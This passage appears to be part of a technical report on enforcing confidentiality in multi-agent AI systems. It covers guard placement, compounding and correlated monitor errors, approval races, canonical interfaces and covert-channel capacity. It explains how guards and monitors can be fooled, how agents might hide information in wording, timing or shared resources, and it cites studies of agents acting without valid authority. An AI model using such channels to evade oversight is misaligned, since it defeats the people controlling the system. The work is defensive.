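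For full coverage, a developer can build a custom store with a check in each operation. LangChain requires five operations: save, fetch, delete, search and list namespaces. Synchronous versions are optional, but they also need checks if the developer provides them. As with OpenAI's sessions, the standard operations do not receive the identity of the node or agent making the request, so the developer must provide it separately. LangChain currently has no standard test suite for custom stores, so developers must test the checks themselves.

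### Checking requests to the model

Most routes eventually pass through a request to the model, because an agent's model can use a complaint from a file, a memory store or workflow state only if the request includes the text. Microsoft's chat middleware receives these requests before the model does. Arcjet notes that OpenAI's kit also has a filter on model input.

This is a much better place to enforce the company's policy than the messages between agents. In the graph from the previous section, the company needed at least six checks to cover the routes into the mail agent. A single check on everything that enters the mail agent's model could cover the text from all of those routes.

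This check has three important limits. First, if the model's provider runs a tool while handling a request, the tool's result may reach the model after the check has finished. Second, an agent can act on data that its model never reads. For example, the mail agent might tell the email tool to attach a file by name, and the tool would send the file's contents even though they never appeared in a request. Third, the check receives text without a reliable record of its source, so it has to recognise customer data from the wording alone. Rewording defeated ChannelGuard in many of its tests.

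### Coverage by route

Most of these hooks have more modest purposes than complete mediation. Microsoft's *Adding Middleware to Agents* (as of April 2026) lists logging, security and other concerns that cut across an application as uses for middleware. Chaganti's developer guide, *Middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework* (May 2026), mentions logging, removing personal data and blocking obvious abuse. OpenAI introduces guardrails with the example of a cheap model that stops unwanted requests before an expensive model processes them.

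OpenAI also states that agent-level guardrails do not run everywhere. For workflows in which one agent manages others, it advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." Its guidance for authorised cybersecurity work is stricter. It says developers should check the target, action, arguments and caller's identity before each sensitive tool call, set separate limits on files, networks and identities, and refuse the action if the reviewer does not respond. This guidance is close to what Anderson required, because the check takes place at the access itself.

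The table compares the routes from the previous section with five places where developers can add checks. No framework here offers all five in this form, and each entry assumes the developer has installed a check.

| Route | Function tool (OpenAI tool guardrails, Microsoft function middleware) | Start of an agent's turn (OpenAI handoff filter, Microsoft agent middleware) | Message delivery (AutoGen intervention handler) | Custom store or session (LangGraph, OpenAI) | Model request (Microsoft chat middleware, OpenAI input filter) |
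|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | No | Yes, for handoffs and agent runs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared conversation history | No | Yes | New messages only | Yes, if kept in a session | Yes |
| Workflow state | Only if a function tool makes the access | No | No | No | Once the text enters a request |
| Long-term memory | Only if a function tool makes the access | No | No | Yes, if kept in the store | Once the text enters a request |
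| Files, logs and instruction files | Only if a function tool makes the access | No | No | No | Once the text enters a request |
| Function tool arguments and results | Yes | No | Only if they travel as runtime messages | No | Results, before the model reads them |
| Outside services | Only through a function tool; OpenAI's guardrails exclude hosted tools | No | No | No | Not if the result arrives while the provider is handling the request |

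## What can a guard learn from the messages it does see?

A guard that inspects every message still makes mistakes, and some of the information it needs isn't in the messages. For example, a file can change after the guard approves a reference to it, and ordinary wording can reveal private data if the sender's choice of words depends on that data.

### How errors add up

Suppose a guard misses 2 percent of the messages it should block, and its misses are independent, so missing one message makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. It stops all of 50 bad messages with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The probability that at least one gets through is:

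1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company's policy treats a single disclosure as a breach, so the 64 percent risk over 50 messages matters more than the 2 percent miss rate for each one. To bring that risk down to 1 percent, the guard could miss only about 1 bad message in 5,000.

Misses are often not independent. A guard will probably treat 50 messages with nearly the same wording alike. In the extreme case, it misses all of them or none. The probability that at least one gets through then falls to 2 percent, but if one does, all 50 do. The average number of misses is still one, the same as if they were independent. An attacker who can find out which wordings pass can succeed much more often, because the 2 percent is an average over test messages that the attacker need not use. ChannelGuard's results on reworded attacks showed how misleading such an average can be.

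Current guards do not reach 2 percent on standard tests. Kachuee and colleagues found that 4.2 to 8.8 percent of attacks still succeeded with MAS-Guard in place, depending on the agent model, compared with 27.1 to 30.9 percent without a guard. They also switched off parts of the design to measure what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against agents running GPT-5.6 Terra. System-level checks cover routes, capabilities, message formats and message content, while local checks run inside each agent's own loop.

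| Benchmark | No guard | System-level checks only | Local checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (attacks that spread between agents) | 24.0 | 11.1 | 23.8 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak (private data) | 23.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Agent Security Bench (attacks on single agents) | 44.6 | 38.9 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| All six benchmarks | 27.1 | 22.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

System-level checks provided most of the protection against attacks that travelled between agents, while local checks provided most of it against attacks on a single agent. Local checks look better in the overall figures because more than half of the attacks came from single-agent benchmarks.

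### Adding a second guard

Developers often put a second guard behind the first. If two guards each miss 10 percent of bad messages and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether errors are independent in guards that check agents' proposed actions, using 560 actions that a guard should block. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for known patterns, with four language models acting as judges.

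| Pair of guards | Separate miss rates | Expected joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5 and 10.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4 and 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |

The rules therefore helped about as much as the arithmetic predicts, but the second judge helped much less. A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in a pair or a larger stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20 percent but added nothing to a stack of three judges, which already caught the same cases. A real attacker could do better against either pair. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the guards, and the rules alone missed 52.9 percent of bad actions in a set from outside their usual domain.

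Adding more judges does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The judges may share weaknesses, or some items may be hard for every model, and the paper's data could not separate these two causes.

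Monitors can fail together because they share a source of evidence, and developers can remove this cause. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small models decide whether to approve payments, with each model checking one of three independent sources. The attacks that reliably led models to approve a fraud passed false information through a source and affected only the models that read it. Zanolini therefore required approval from models reading at least two different sources, instead of counting votes. This rule blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety. It failed a worst-case test in which an attack persuaded so many models to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from one source. For the attacks tested, Zanolini fixed this by adding a conventional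 program that compared the payment's fields with the records.

Guards that all read the same message depend on the same evidence. If the planner claims to have a manager's approval, having a second model read that claim therefore adds little. A record of approvals that the agents cannot edit would give the company independent evidence.

### When the content changes after the check

A guard's decision can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the receiving agent acts on the message. Say the records agent asks the mail agent to send the file "claim-form.pdf" from the shared folder. The guard opens the file, finds a blank form and passes the message. Before the mail agent attaches the file, the records agent saves a customer's completed form under the same name while working on another task. The mail agent then emails the customer's details, which were not in the file when the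 guard checked it.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition, which MITRE lists as *CWE-367* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. It does not affect text inside the message if the recipient gets exactly the text the guard checked. But agents often send references, such as the identifiers in Microsoft's shared-state example. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, also lets part of a message be an address that points to outside content, as Instaclustr notes.

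Agents' ordinary work offers many opportunities for this failure. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office work, each requiring at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call read something and a later call assumed that it had not changed. They tried three remedies:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
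- An automatic detector found 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 percent in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two tool calls into one cut the average delay between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Together, the remedies reduced the share of runs with the weakness from 12 to 8 percent. A shorter delay makes a harmful change less likely, but the agent can still act on an outdated check.

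The same weakness has appeared in products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reviewed 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. One of the five concerned the code editor Cursor. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), versions up to 1.2.4 kept trusting a tool configuration that a user had approved once, even after someone modified it. Version 1.3 asks for approval again after every modification, as The Hacker News reported in *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

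Developers can't count on agents to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agent got no notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted without valid authority in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25 of 36. When the system sent a notice before the final step, those numbers fell to 0 and 1, but smaller models often went ahead despite the notice.

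The more reliable repairs tie an approval to exactly what the approver saw. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), an approval is a receipt that records the approver, the action, the target and the exact version of the work. The system accepts it once, and only if that version is still current. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties the approval to the surrounding facts. If someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

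Checking again just before acting leaves a small gap between the check and the action, so Santos-Grueiro's design makes them a single indivisible step. It also keeps the facts about each approval together. For example, a manager might approve a change to version 7 of a ticket, approve it again when the ticket moves to version 8, and then withdraw the second approval. If a system checked separately whether any approval was in force and whether any approval named the current version, both checks would pass, even though the only approval still in force is for version 7. The design added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

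In all these repairs, the final check happens where the action takes effect. A message guard can help by recording a fingerprint of the file it inspected, a short value computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever they do. The email tool then has to compute the fingerprint of the file it is about to send and compare the two.

### What the messages leave open

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, asked what an auditor could conclude from perfect knowledge of an agent's messages. A sender has a private state S, such as the contents of a customer file, and sends a message Z to a receiver. The auditor reads the messages without changing them and knows exactly how often each private state and each message occurs, how an authorised sender would behave and how the receiver responds. The auditor lacks only a trusted record of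 which private state the sender had when it sent each message.

The paper measures leakage in bits, using entropy. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The leakage is the mutual information between the private state and the message, which is the average amount by which reading the message reduces uncertainty about the state:

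I(S; Z) = H(S) + H(Z) − H(S, Z)

Here H(S, Z) is the entropy of the state and message taken together. Mutual information is 0 if the message is unrelated to the private state and H(S) if the message reveals the state completely.

The auditor can calculate H(S) and H(Z), but H(S, Z) depends on which states go with which messages. **Pandey and colleagues proved that a fixed distribution of messages is compatible with any leakage from 0 to G.** G is the largest mutual information that any joint distribution of states and messages can have while keeping the known frequencies of both:

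G = H(S) + H(Z) − (smallest possible H(S, Z))

In a small example from the paper, the private state is one fair bit, and the sender has two messages with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The bit could represent whether a customer has a complaint on file, which half of customers do, and the messages could be "ready" and "waiting". The table gives the probability of each combination of complaint status and message under two possible senders.

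| Sender | No complaint, "ready" | No complaint, "waiting" | Complaint, "ready" | Complaint, "waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Greatest leakage | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In both rows, half of the customers have a complaint and two-thirds of the messages are "ready", so the auditor's figures are identical. The entropy of the private bit is 1 and that of the message is 0.918. For the second row, the entropy of the two together is 1.459, the smallest value that these frequencies allow. Therefore:

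G = 1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits

With the second sender, "waiting" always means that the customer has a complaint, while "ready" means that the customer has none 75 percent of the time. Someone who guesses from the word is right five times in six, compared with half the time with the first sender. Both words are harmless, and each appears exactly as often as it should.

The same limit applies to a guard that decides from the messages alone, because any rule it uses would raise alarms at the same rate for both senders. Even the ideal guard in the running example would find no customer data in either word.

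Observing for longer does not resolve the guard's uncertainty about leakage if the sender keeps the distribution of the whole conversation unchanged. The range of possible leakage can grow faster than the number of messages. Two rounds of the same case allow up to 1.394 bits if the sender knows both private bits from the start, and up to 1.099 if it learns the second only after sending the first message. Both are more than twice the one-round maximum of 0.459. Checking each round separately would be weaker than checking the whole conversation, because it would miss patterns across rounds, such as two messages that always match when they should vary independently.

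Even a guard that knows the correct task decision cannot always tell whether messages leak private information. Pandey and colleagues divided the private state into the part the task needs and the rest. They constructed two senders that made every task decision correctly and produced the same combinations of decisions, messages and receiver actions with the same frequencies, but one of them revealed an extra private bit in every message. In their experiment with a small language model, messages that leaked private information served the task almost as well as honest ones and escaped detection by monitors that lacked the private data.

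### When an audit does settle the question

An auditor who knows only how often each message occurs can determine the leakage in just two cases, when the private state has only one possible value or when the sender always sends the same message. The leakage is zero in both cases.

The condition is less strict if the auditor also knows how the messages depend on the task decision. Each decision must then either determine the rest of the private state or have only one authorised message. When this condition holds, the total leakage is exactly what the messages reveal about the decision. The records-and-mail team would meet it if the records agent had only one authorised message for each standard letter it could request.

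A trusted record linking each private state to its message would also help. The company might create one by having the file tool log which customer file was open when the records agent wrote each message. An auditor who knew exactly how often each state and message occur together could calculate the mutual information between them. But the auditor still wouldn't know what a receiver could learn if it shared a secret key with the sender.

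An audit that compares a sender with an authorised one also assumes that the authorised sender doesn't leak restricted information. In the experiment, the honest model's prompt prohibited mentioning certain administrative fields, but 18.8 percent of its messages still stated at least one of the values. A new sender could match the honest model perfectly and leak just as much.

### Forwarding only the decision

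An audit settles the leakage if each task decision has only one possible message, and a system can enforce this instead of hoping for it. Pandey and colleagues call the mechanism a canonical interface. They tested it on a task in which an agent reads an incident report and chooses one of 16 routes, each a combination of a type of fault and a level of severity. The report also contains administrative fields that the receiver does not need. The interface works as follows:

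1. The agent writes its message as usual, including a short summary.
2. Ordinary code extracts the route, using the same rules as the receiver.
3. The code discards the original message and forwards one fixed text for that route, or "REJECT" if it finds no valid route.
4. The receiver acts on the fixed text.

The summary, the wording and the punctuation never reach the receiver. The receiver's decisions, including the wrong ones, stay the same because it only ever used the route. They stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons in the test.

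The interface has 17 possible outputs, so one message can carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, about anything. Most of that capacity goes to the route, which the receiver is supposed to learn. A much tighter bound applies to everything else. Let ε (epsilon) be the proportion of messages with the wrong route. Take a private attribute that is balanced, meaning that it has two values and both are equally likely for every correct route. Then, for someone who already knows the correct route:

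leakage about the attribute ≤ 2ε bits per message

When the route is correct, the forwarded text contains nothing beyond the route, and the route reveals nothing about a balanced attribute. Only routing errors can carry information about the attribute, so a sender has to make more errors to leak more.

In the test, 115 of 8,192 messages had the wrong route, an error rate of 1.4 percent. The bound is therefore 0.028 bits out of the attribute's 1 bit. No one reading the forwarded messages could guess the attribute correctly more than 51.4 percent of the time on this test set. The bound also holds when the sender and receiver share a secret key, a case the audit could not cover. For private data in general, without assuming balance, the bound was 0.163 bits.

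This result is much stronger than a low miss rate on a set of known attacks because it holds for every possible sender. The company can also check a sample of the records agent's decisions against the customer files and use the error rate to estimate how much could be leaking through the forwarded text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar design that restricts the type of data. An agent that reads untrusted material can send a more powerful agent only certain types, such as whole numbers and decimals, and no free text. This is meant to keep hidden instructions from reaching the powerful agent, because a number cannot contain a written instruction. For confidentiality, the restriction is much looser than the canonical interface, because an unrestricted 64-bit whole number can carry up to 64 bits of private data, while a choice among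 17 fixed texts can carry about 4 bits.

The company could use a canonical interface in which the records agent chooses one of five standard letters and sends the mail agent only its number. The number still reveals something about the customer, since a letter of apology suggests a complaint, so the policy has to permit that disclosure. The number also refers to a stored template, which someone could edit after the check, so the email tool would need to confirm that it was sending the approved version.

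The guarantee has several limits. The bound covers only one round, so small amounts of information about the same customer can add up over many messages. The receiver must be fixed and must act only on the extracted decision, so developers would have to redesign a language model that reads the whole message and adjusts its behaviour to the tone. The code that rewrites the messages must also be trustworthy, and it controls only their content, so message timing and the shared folder can still carry information. The measured error rate comes from a small model and 64 invented records, so a company would have to measure its own.

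The most restrictive condition is that the task must fit a fixed format. Choosing a letter, setting a priority and approving a refund all fit. Answering an unusual complaint in the customer's own terms does not fit, because the mail agent needs details that nobody could list in advance. For such tasks, the company has to let some free text through and rely on a guard's judgement or a person's approval.

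## How does covert-channel analysis apply to a team of agents?

Covert-channel analysis is a set of methods for finding routes that nobody designed for communication and estimating how much information each can carry. Security engineers developed it for operating systems shared by several users. Agents also share resources, so most of the analysis applies to them, but language models add a route that the original methods did not need to cover.

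### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a user who runs someone else's program on private data. Access controls can stop the program from reading anything the user has not given it. The confinement problem is how to stop it from sending the data it does receive to the program's owner. Unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong results, a leak usually leaves no sign.

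The records agent is in the same position as that program. It has to read customer files, and the company wants to keep their contents from the mail agent.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a program that saves the data in its owner's directory. In a less obvious one, a program that charges for its work can encode information in the amount on the bill. A program can also slow down the whole computer slightly, which another program can detect. Lampson noted that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly.

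The simplest solution is to forbid the program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. A more workable rule is to also confine any untrusted program it calls. Under this rule, a ticket tool that receives customer data needs the same restrictions as the records agent.

Lampson's remedy for the remaining outputs was masking, in which the user, not the program, determines what goes into them. A bill reveals nothing new if the user can calculate it in advance from a price list. The operating system then has to make the program's behaviour match what the user specified, for example by slowing the program down. Since this can take substantial computing resources, Lampson suggested just limiting the capacity of the covert channels if the user can accept some leakage.

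### Storage and timing channels

Lampson used "covert channel" only for effects such as the load on the computer and treated stored data separately. The term later covered both. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, distinguishes two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the system's resources so that another process gets faster or slower responses.

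Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguished storage channels from timing channels by what the receiver observes. Suppose the ticket tool answers either "accepted" or "limit reached", and both answers take the same time. An agent that can affect which answer another agent gets has a storage channel. If the answer is always "accepted" but takes longer when the tool is busy, the agent has a timing channel. Some channels combine both types.

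Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, saw no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels. The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. Developers can close a storage channel by changing what a response contains, but to close a timing channel they have to control when the response arrives.

### The shared resource matrix

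Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, is a systematic way to search for both types. It has four steps:

1. List the attributes of every shared resource. One resource can have several, such as the contents of a memory store and the space left in it.
2. For each operation, mark which attributes it reads and which it modifies. An operation reads an attribute if its result depends on it, even if it never displays the value.
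3. Add indirect reads. If an operation reads attribute A and modifies attribute B, then B may now depend on A, so every operation that reads B also reads A indirectly. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
4. Find every attribute that one agent can modify and another can read, and test whether it can really carry information.

We need a few more details to fill in a matrix for the records-and-mail team. The memory store has a fixed size and rejects new notes when it is full. The ticket tool limits how many calls the whole team can make per minute. Every night, an indexing program reads the shared folder and replaces one fixed-length note in the memory store with a summary of the files. The three agents can use all the other operations.

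In the table, R means the operation reads the attribute, M means the operation modifies it, and (R) marks an indirect read added in step 3.

| Attribute | Save file | Open file | Nightly index | Store note | Search notes | Update ticket | Look up ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder: file contents | M | R | R | | (R) | | |
| Memory store: note contents | | | M | M | R | | |
| Memory store: space left | | | | R, M | (R) | | |
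| Ticket: status | | | | | | M, (R) | R |
| Rate limit: calls left this minute | | | | | | R, M | R, M |

The most important indirect read is in the top row. An agent that searches the notes can find the nightly summary, which depends on the files in the folder. Even if the company took away the mail agent's access to the folder, some of the folder's contents could still reach the agent through the memory store.

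Searching the notes also indirectly reads the space left, because a note is missing if there was no room to store it. The indirect read of the ticket status is a false alarm. Looking up a ticket reads its status and uses one call, so the method treats the number of calls left as dependent on the status. But each look-up uses one call whatever the status, so an agent can't infer the status from the number of calls left.

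Step 4 removes such false alarms. For a storage channel, Kemmerer required that both parties have access to the attribute, that the sender can change it, that the receiver can detect the change, and that both have a way to start communicating and stay synchronized. For a timing channel, both also need a source of time, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. An analyst can dismiss a candidate if the policy already allows the same parties to communicate or if the attribute can't carry useful information.

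Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. Starting a new process changed the system's table of open files, so it appeared in the matrix as a possible way to send a signal. But a receiver could detect only new entries in the table, and starting a process increased the count of processes using a file without adding an entry.

For the company's policy, the test gives these results in the direction from the records agent to the mail agent:

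| Attribute | Result | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | Ordinary route, both directly and through the nightly summary | Check reads from the folder and keep restricted files out of the index |
| Note contents | Ordinary route | Check reads from the memory store |
| Space left | Covert storage channel | Give each agent its own space |
| Ticket status | Ordinary route that can carry more than its purpose requires | Limit how often it can change, or have fixed code set it |
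| Calls left | Covert storage channel | Give each agent its own allowance |

Repairs to the space channel must account for indirect reads. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, requires the store to remove entries silently when its untrusted part is full, because an error message would reveal how full it was. In the records-and-mail team, silent removal would not be enough, because an agent could still search for its own note and find it missing. Giving each agent separate space prevents one agent's writes from displacing another's notes, but leaves some space unused.

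Other attributes need their own rows. If the ticket tool numbers tickets in order, an agent that creates two tickets can tell from the gap between their numbers how many others were created in the meantime. Gligor describes the same weakness in the process numbers of operating systems, where the channel carries 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random reduced that rate to almost nothing and added very little overhead. Access records also need rows. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that someone who watches the pattern of reads and writes in a shared memory can reconstruct a workflow without reading the contents.

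The matrix misses any channel that uses an attribute nobody listed. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Estimating capacity

The capacity of a channel is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang define it using mutual information, the measure of leakage from the previous section. If X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver observes and E(T) is the average time that each use takes, then:

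capacity = max I(X; Y) / E(T)

The maximum is over all the frequencies with which the sender could use the available signals. In the simplest case, the channel has no errors and the sender can choose one of N values every T seconds, so the formula becomes:

capacity = (log₂ N) / T

Suppose a ticket's status can be "new", "open", "waiting" or "closed", and the ticket tool allows it to change once every 10 seconds. A choice among four values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the capacity is 2/10 = 0.2 bits per second. Sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 128/0.2 = 640 seconds, or almost 11 minutes. Sending a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a customer has complained, takes only one change.

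This estimate assumes that changes take effect only at fixed 10-second marks. If the tool instead requires a gap of at least 10 seconds between changes and shows the exact second of each one, their timing can also carry information. The capacity then rises to about 0.37 bits per second, and sending the key takes less than six minutes. The company can restore the lower capacity by having the tool publish changes only at the fixed marks.

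The limit also has to cover all the tickets together. Fifty tickets that can change independently have a combined capacity of 50 × 0.2 = 10 bits per second, enough to send the key in 13 seconds. The evaluation criteria did not require developers to add up channel capacities, but Gligor recommends considering the total when analysing the threat to a particular system.

Gligor also advises estimating the maximum rate on the assumption that no other processes interfere. Other processes can reduce the rate, by up to about 75 percent in one analysis, but a defender cannot rely on this because those processes may be idle when someone uses the channel.

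### Thresholds and the size of the secret

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds:

- More than 100 bits per second is high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, or 0.1 bits per second.

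At 0.2 bits per second, the ticket status would be under the limit of 1 bit per second that is acceptable in most settings, but over the 0.1 that calls for an audit. At that rate it can leak a key in 11 minutes and a yes-or-no fact almost immediately. Gligor noted that no specific policy justified either limit, and used two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data.

In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the guideline calls high, leaks only about 18 images in an hour. That is less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and an audit would probably detect a leak that lasted that long. In the other example, a system creates 64-bit keys that remain valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second reveals a key in less than 11 minutes. Keeping the key secret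 for the full eight hours would require a limit of about 0.002 bits per second.

The effect is clear if we apply the ticket's rate to secrets of different sizes:

| Secret | Size | Shortest time at 0.2 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer has complained | 1 bit | One status change |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 11 minutes |
| Complaint of 2,000 characters, uncompressed | 16,000 bits | 22 hours |
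| Satellite image | 2.1 million bits | 4 months |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | 1.3 million years |

Limiting the status to one change every 100 seconds would make each transfer take ten times longer. This would help protect the full complaint, which would take more than nine days to send, but the yes-or-no fact would still need only one change.

AI companies use the same reasoning to protect their models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are so large that copying them out at the restricted rate takes a long time, which gives the company a chance to detect and stop the theft.

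Capacity can be misleading for short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that carries one bit in the first time unit and another in the next two, with the time doubling for each further bit. Its capacity is zero because its average rate approaches zero over time, but it delivers the first 4 bits without error in 15 time units. They therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which also considers how long the message is and how accurately it arrives.

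A rate limit cannot hide the fact that a customer has complained. The company has to make the ticket status independent of the customer files or accept the disclosure. Following Lampson's masking principle, ordinary code could set the status from a schedule that is the same for all customers. But if the mail agent needs to know that a complaint is waiting, the policy has to permit disclosing that bit.

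### What changes with language models

The classical methods assume that an analyst can list the operations and read their specifications. The matrix works well for the ticket tool, but anything in a language model's input can influence anything it writes. A cautious analyst would therefore treat each turn of an agent as one operation that reads everything in the request to the model and modifies everything the agent's tools can change. Adding the indirect reads then fills much of the matrix, and the analyst has little basis for ruling out any entry.

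The wording of a message can also carry much more information than a ticket status, because natural language offers many ways to express the same meaning. If a message has ten places where two wordings are equally good, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equivalent versions, and the choice among them can carry up to 10 bits. A guard that checks the meaning would approve every version.

In older systems, a sender and a receiver usually had to agree on a code beforehand, and often the same person wrote both programs. Agents may not need to agree beforehand, because models with similar training can share expectations about which wording suggests which meaning. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that these expectations can serve as a common code and that some frontier agents can set up covert channels unaided. An analyst should therefore not dismiss a candidate in step 4 just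 because the agents have had no chance to agree on a code.

### Capacity budgets and fixed formats

A capacity budget limits how much information may pass through an outlet, whatever form the information takes. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a separate budget for each destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and each outgoing message uses some of it according to how much hidden information the message could contain. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The monitor deliberately overestimates the hidden information, so harmless content such as a random reference number sometimes counts against the budget.

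*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, keeps an account for each kind of secret. The paper proves that an agent cannot leak more about a secret than the amount of that kind of information it has taken in or the amount of output it has sent, whichever is smaller. This follows from a general result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. The system updates the account when the agent reads the secret, because once the model has processed it, nobody can tell which parts of the output depend on it.

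The limit applies to the running totals, not to each message. If the records agent picks one of five standard letters, each choice carries at most log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3. After 100 letters, the total could reach 232 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit key. The company would need to limit the total for as long as the key remains valid.

Fixed formats make it easy to calculate how much information an output can carry. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks output types by this capacity, from a yes-or-no answer through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then refuse free text derived from untrusted material but allow an agent to act on a yes-or-no answer from the same source, because the material can influence that action by at most 1 bit.

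Budgets can work for free text too, but they provide weaker protection. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud model helps a local model answer questions about private documents. The cloud model receives the answer but not the documents, and a ledger limits how far each answer can depend on the documents. When asked questions designed to extract a secret code planted in the documents, the local model on its own revealed it in 47 of 48 cases. With a budget of 16 nats (about 23 bits) per answer, it never did.

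The median short answer used 10 nats, and limiting short answers to 16 nats had little effect on their accuracy. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems averaged 52 to 72 nats. A 16-nat limit, or about 23 bits, can keep a long code from leaking in one answer, but it still lets through a yes-or-no fact about a customer, which takes only one bit.

### Padding, batching and what remains

Budgets for content do not cover the size and timing of messages. If a message can have any length from 1 to 4,096 characters, the length alone can carry up to 12 bits. Padding every message to one of four sizes reduces this to 2 bits. Padding them all to one size reduces it to zero, but a one-line message then takes up as much space as the longest one.

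Batching does the same for timing. If the company releases the records agent's messages only once a minute, exactly when the agent wrote each one no longer matters. Whether a message appears in a given minute can still carry 1 bit, or 0.017 bits per second. This is well below the audit threshold of 0.1 bits per second, but it adds up to 480 bits over an eight-hour day. Batching also delays messages by half a minute on average. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose *AgenticOS*, an operating system for agents that combines fixed time windows and padded blocks with templates and rate limits. They expect these measures to reduce covert channels but not eliminate them.

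Metere measured how much information got through such defences. Fifteen programs hid random bits in text, images or sound, and a matching decoder for each program tried to recover them. The residual capacity was the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. The monitor ran both with default settings, which enforce only changes that should not alter a message's visible content, and with all its defences active. The table shows the results for text.

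| What could carry hidden bits | Reduction by default | Reduction with full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters and the order of data fields | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms and encoded blocks of text | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Time between messages | Not enforced | 100 percent |

The default settings achieved an average reduction of 60.2 percent for text. They detected the channels in the second row in every trial but let the messages through, because rewriting them could damage legitimate content such as program code or a formatted table. Full enforcement therefore requires the company to accept some damaged messages. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Only releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it, and this delays them.

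Some channels can't be reduced below a certain capacity without making them useless. For example, an image's average brightness can carry information, but making every image equally bright would ruin the images. The monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. A test program that hid 1 bit per image still worked.

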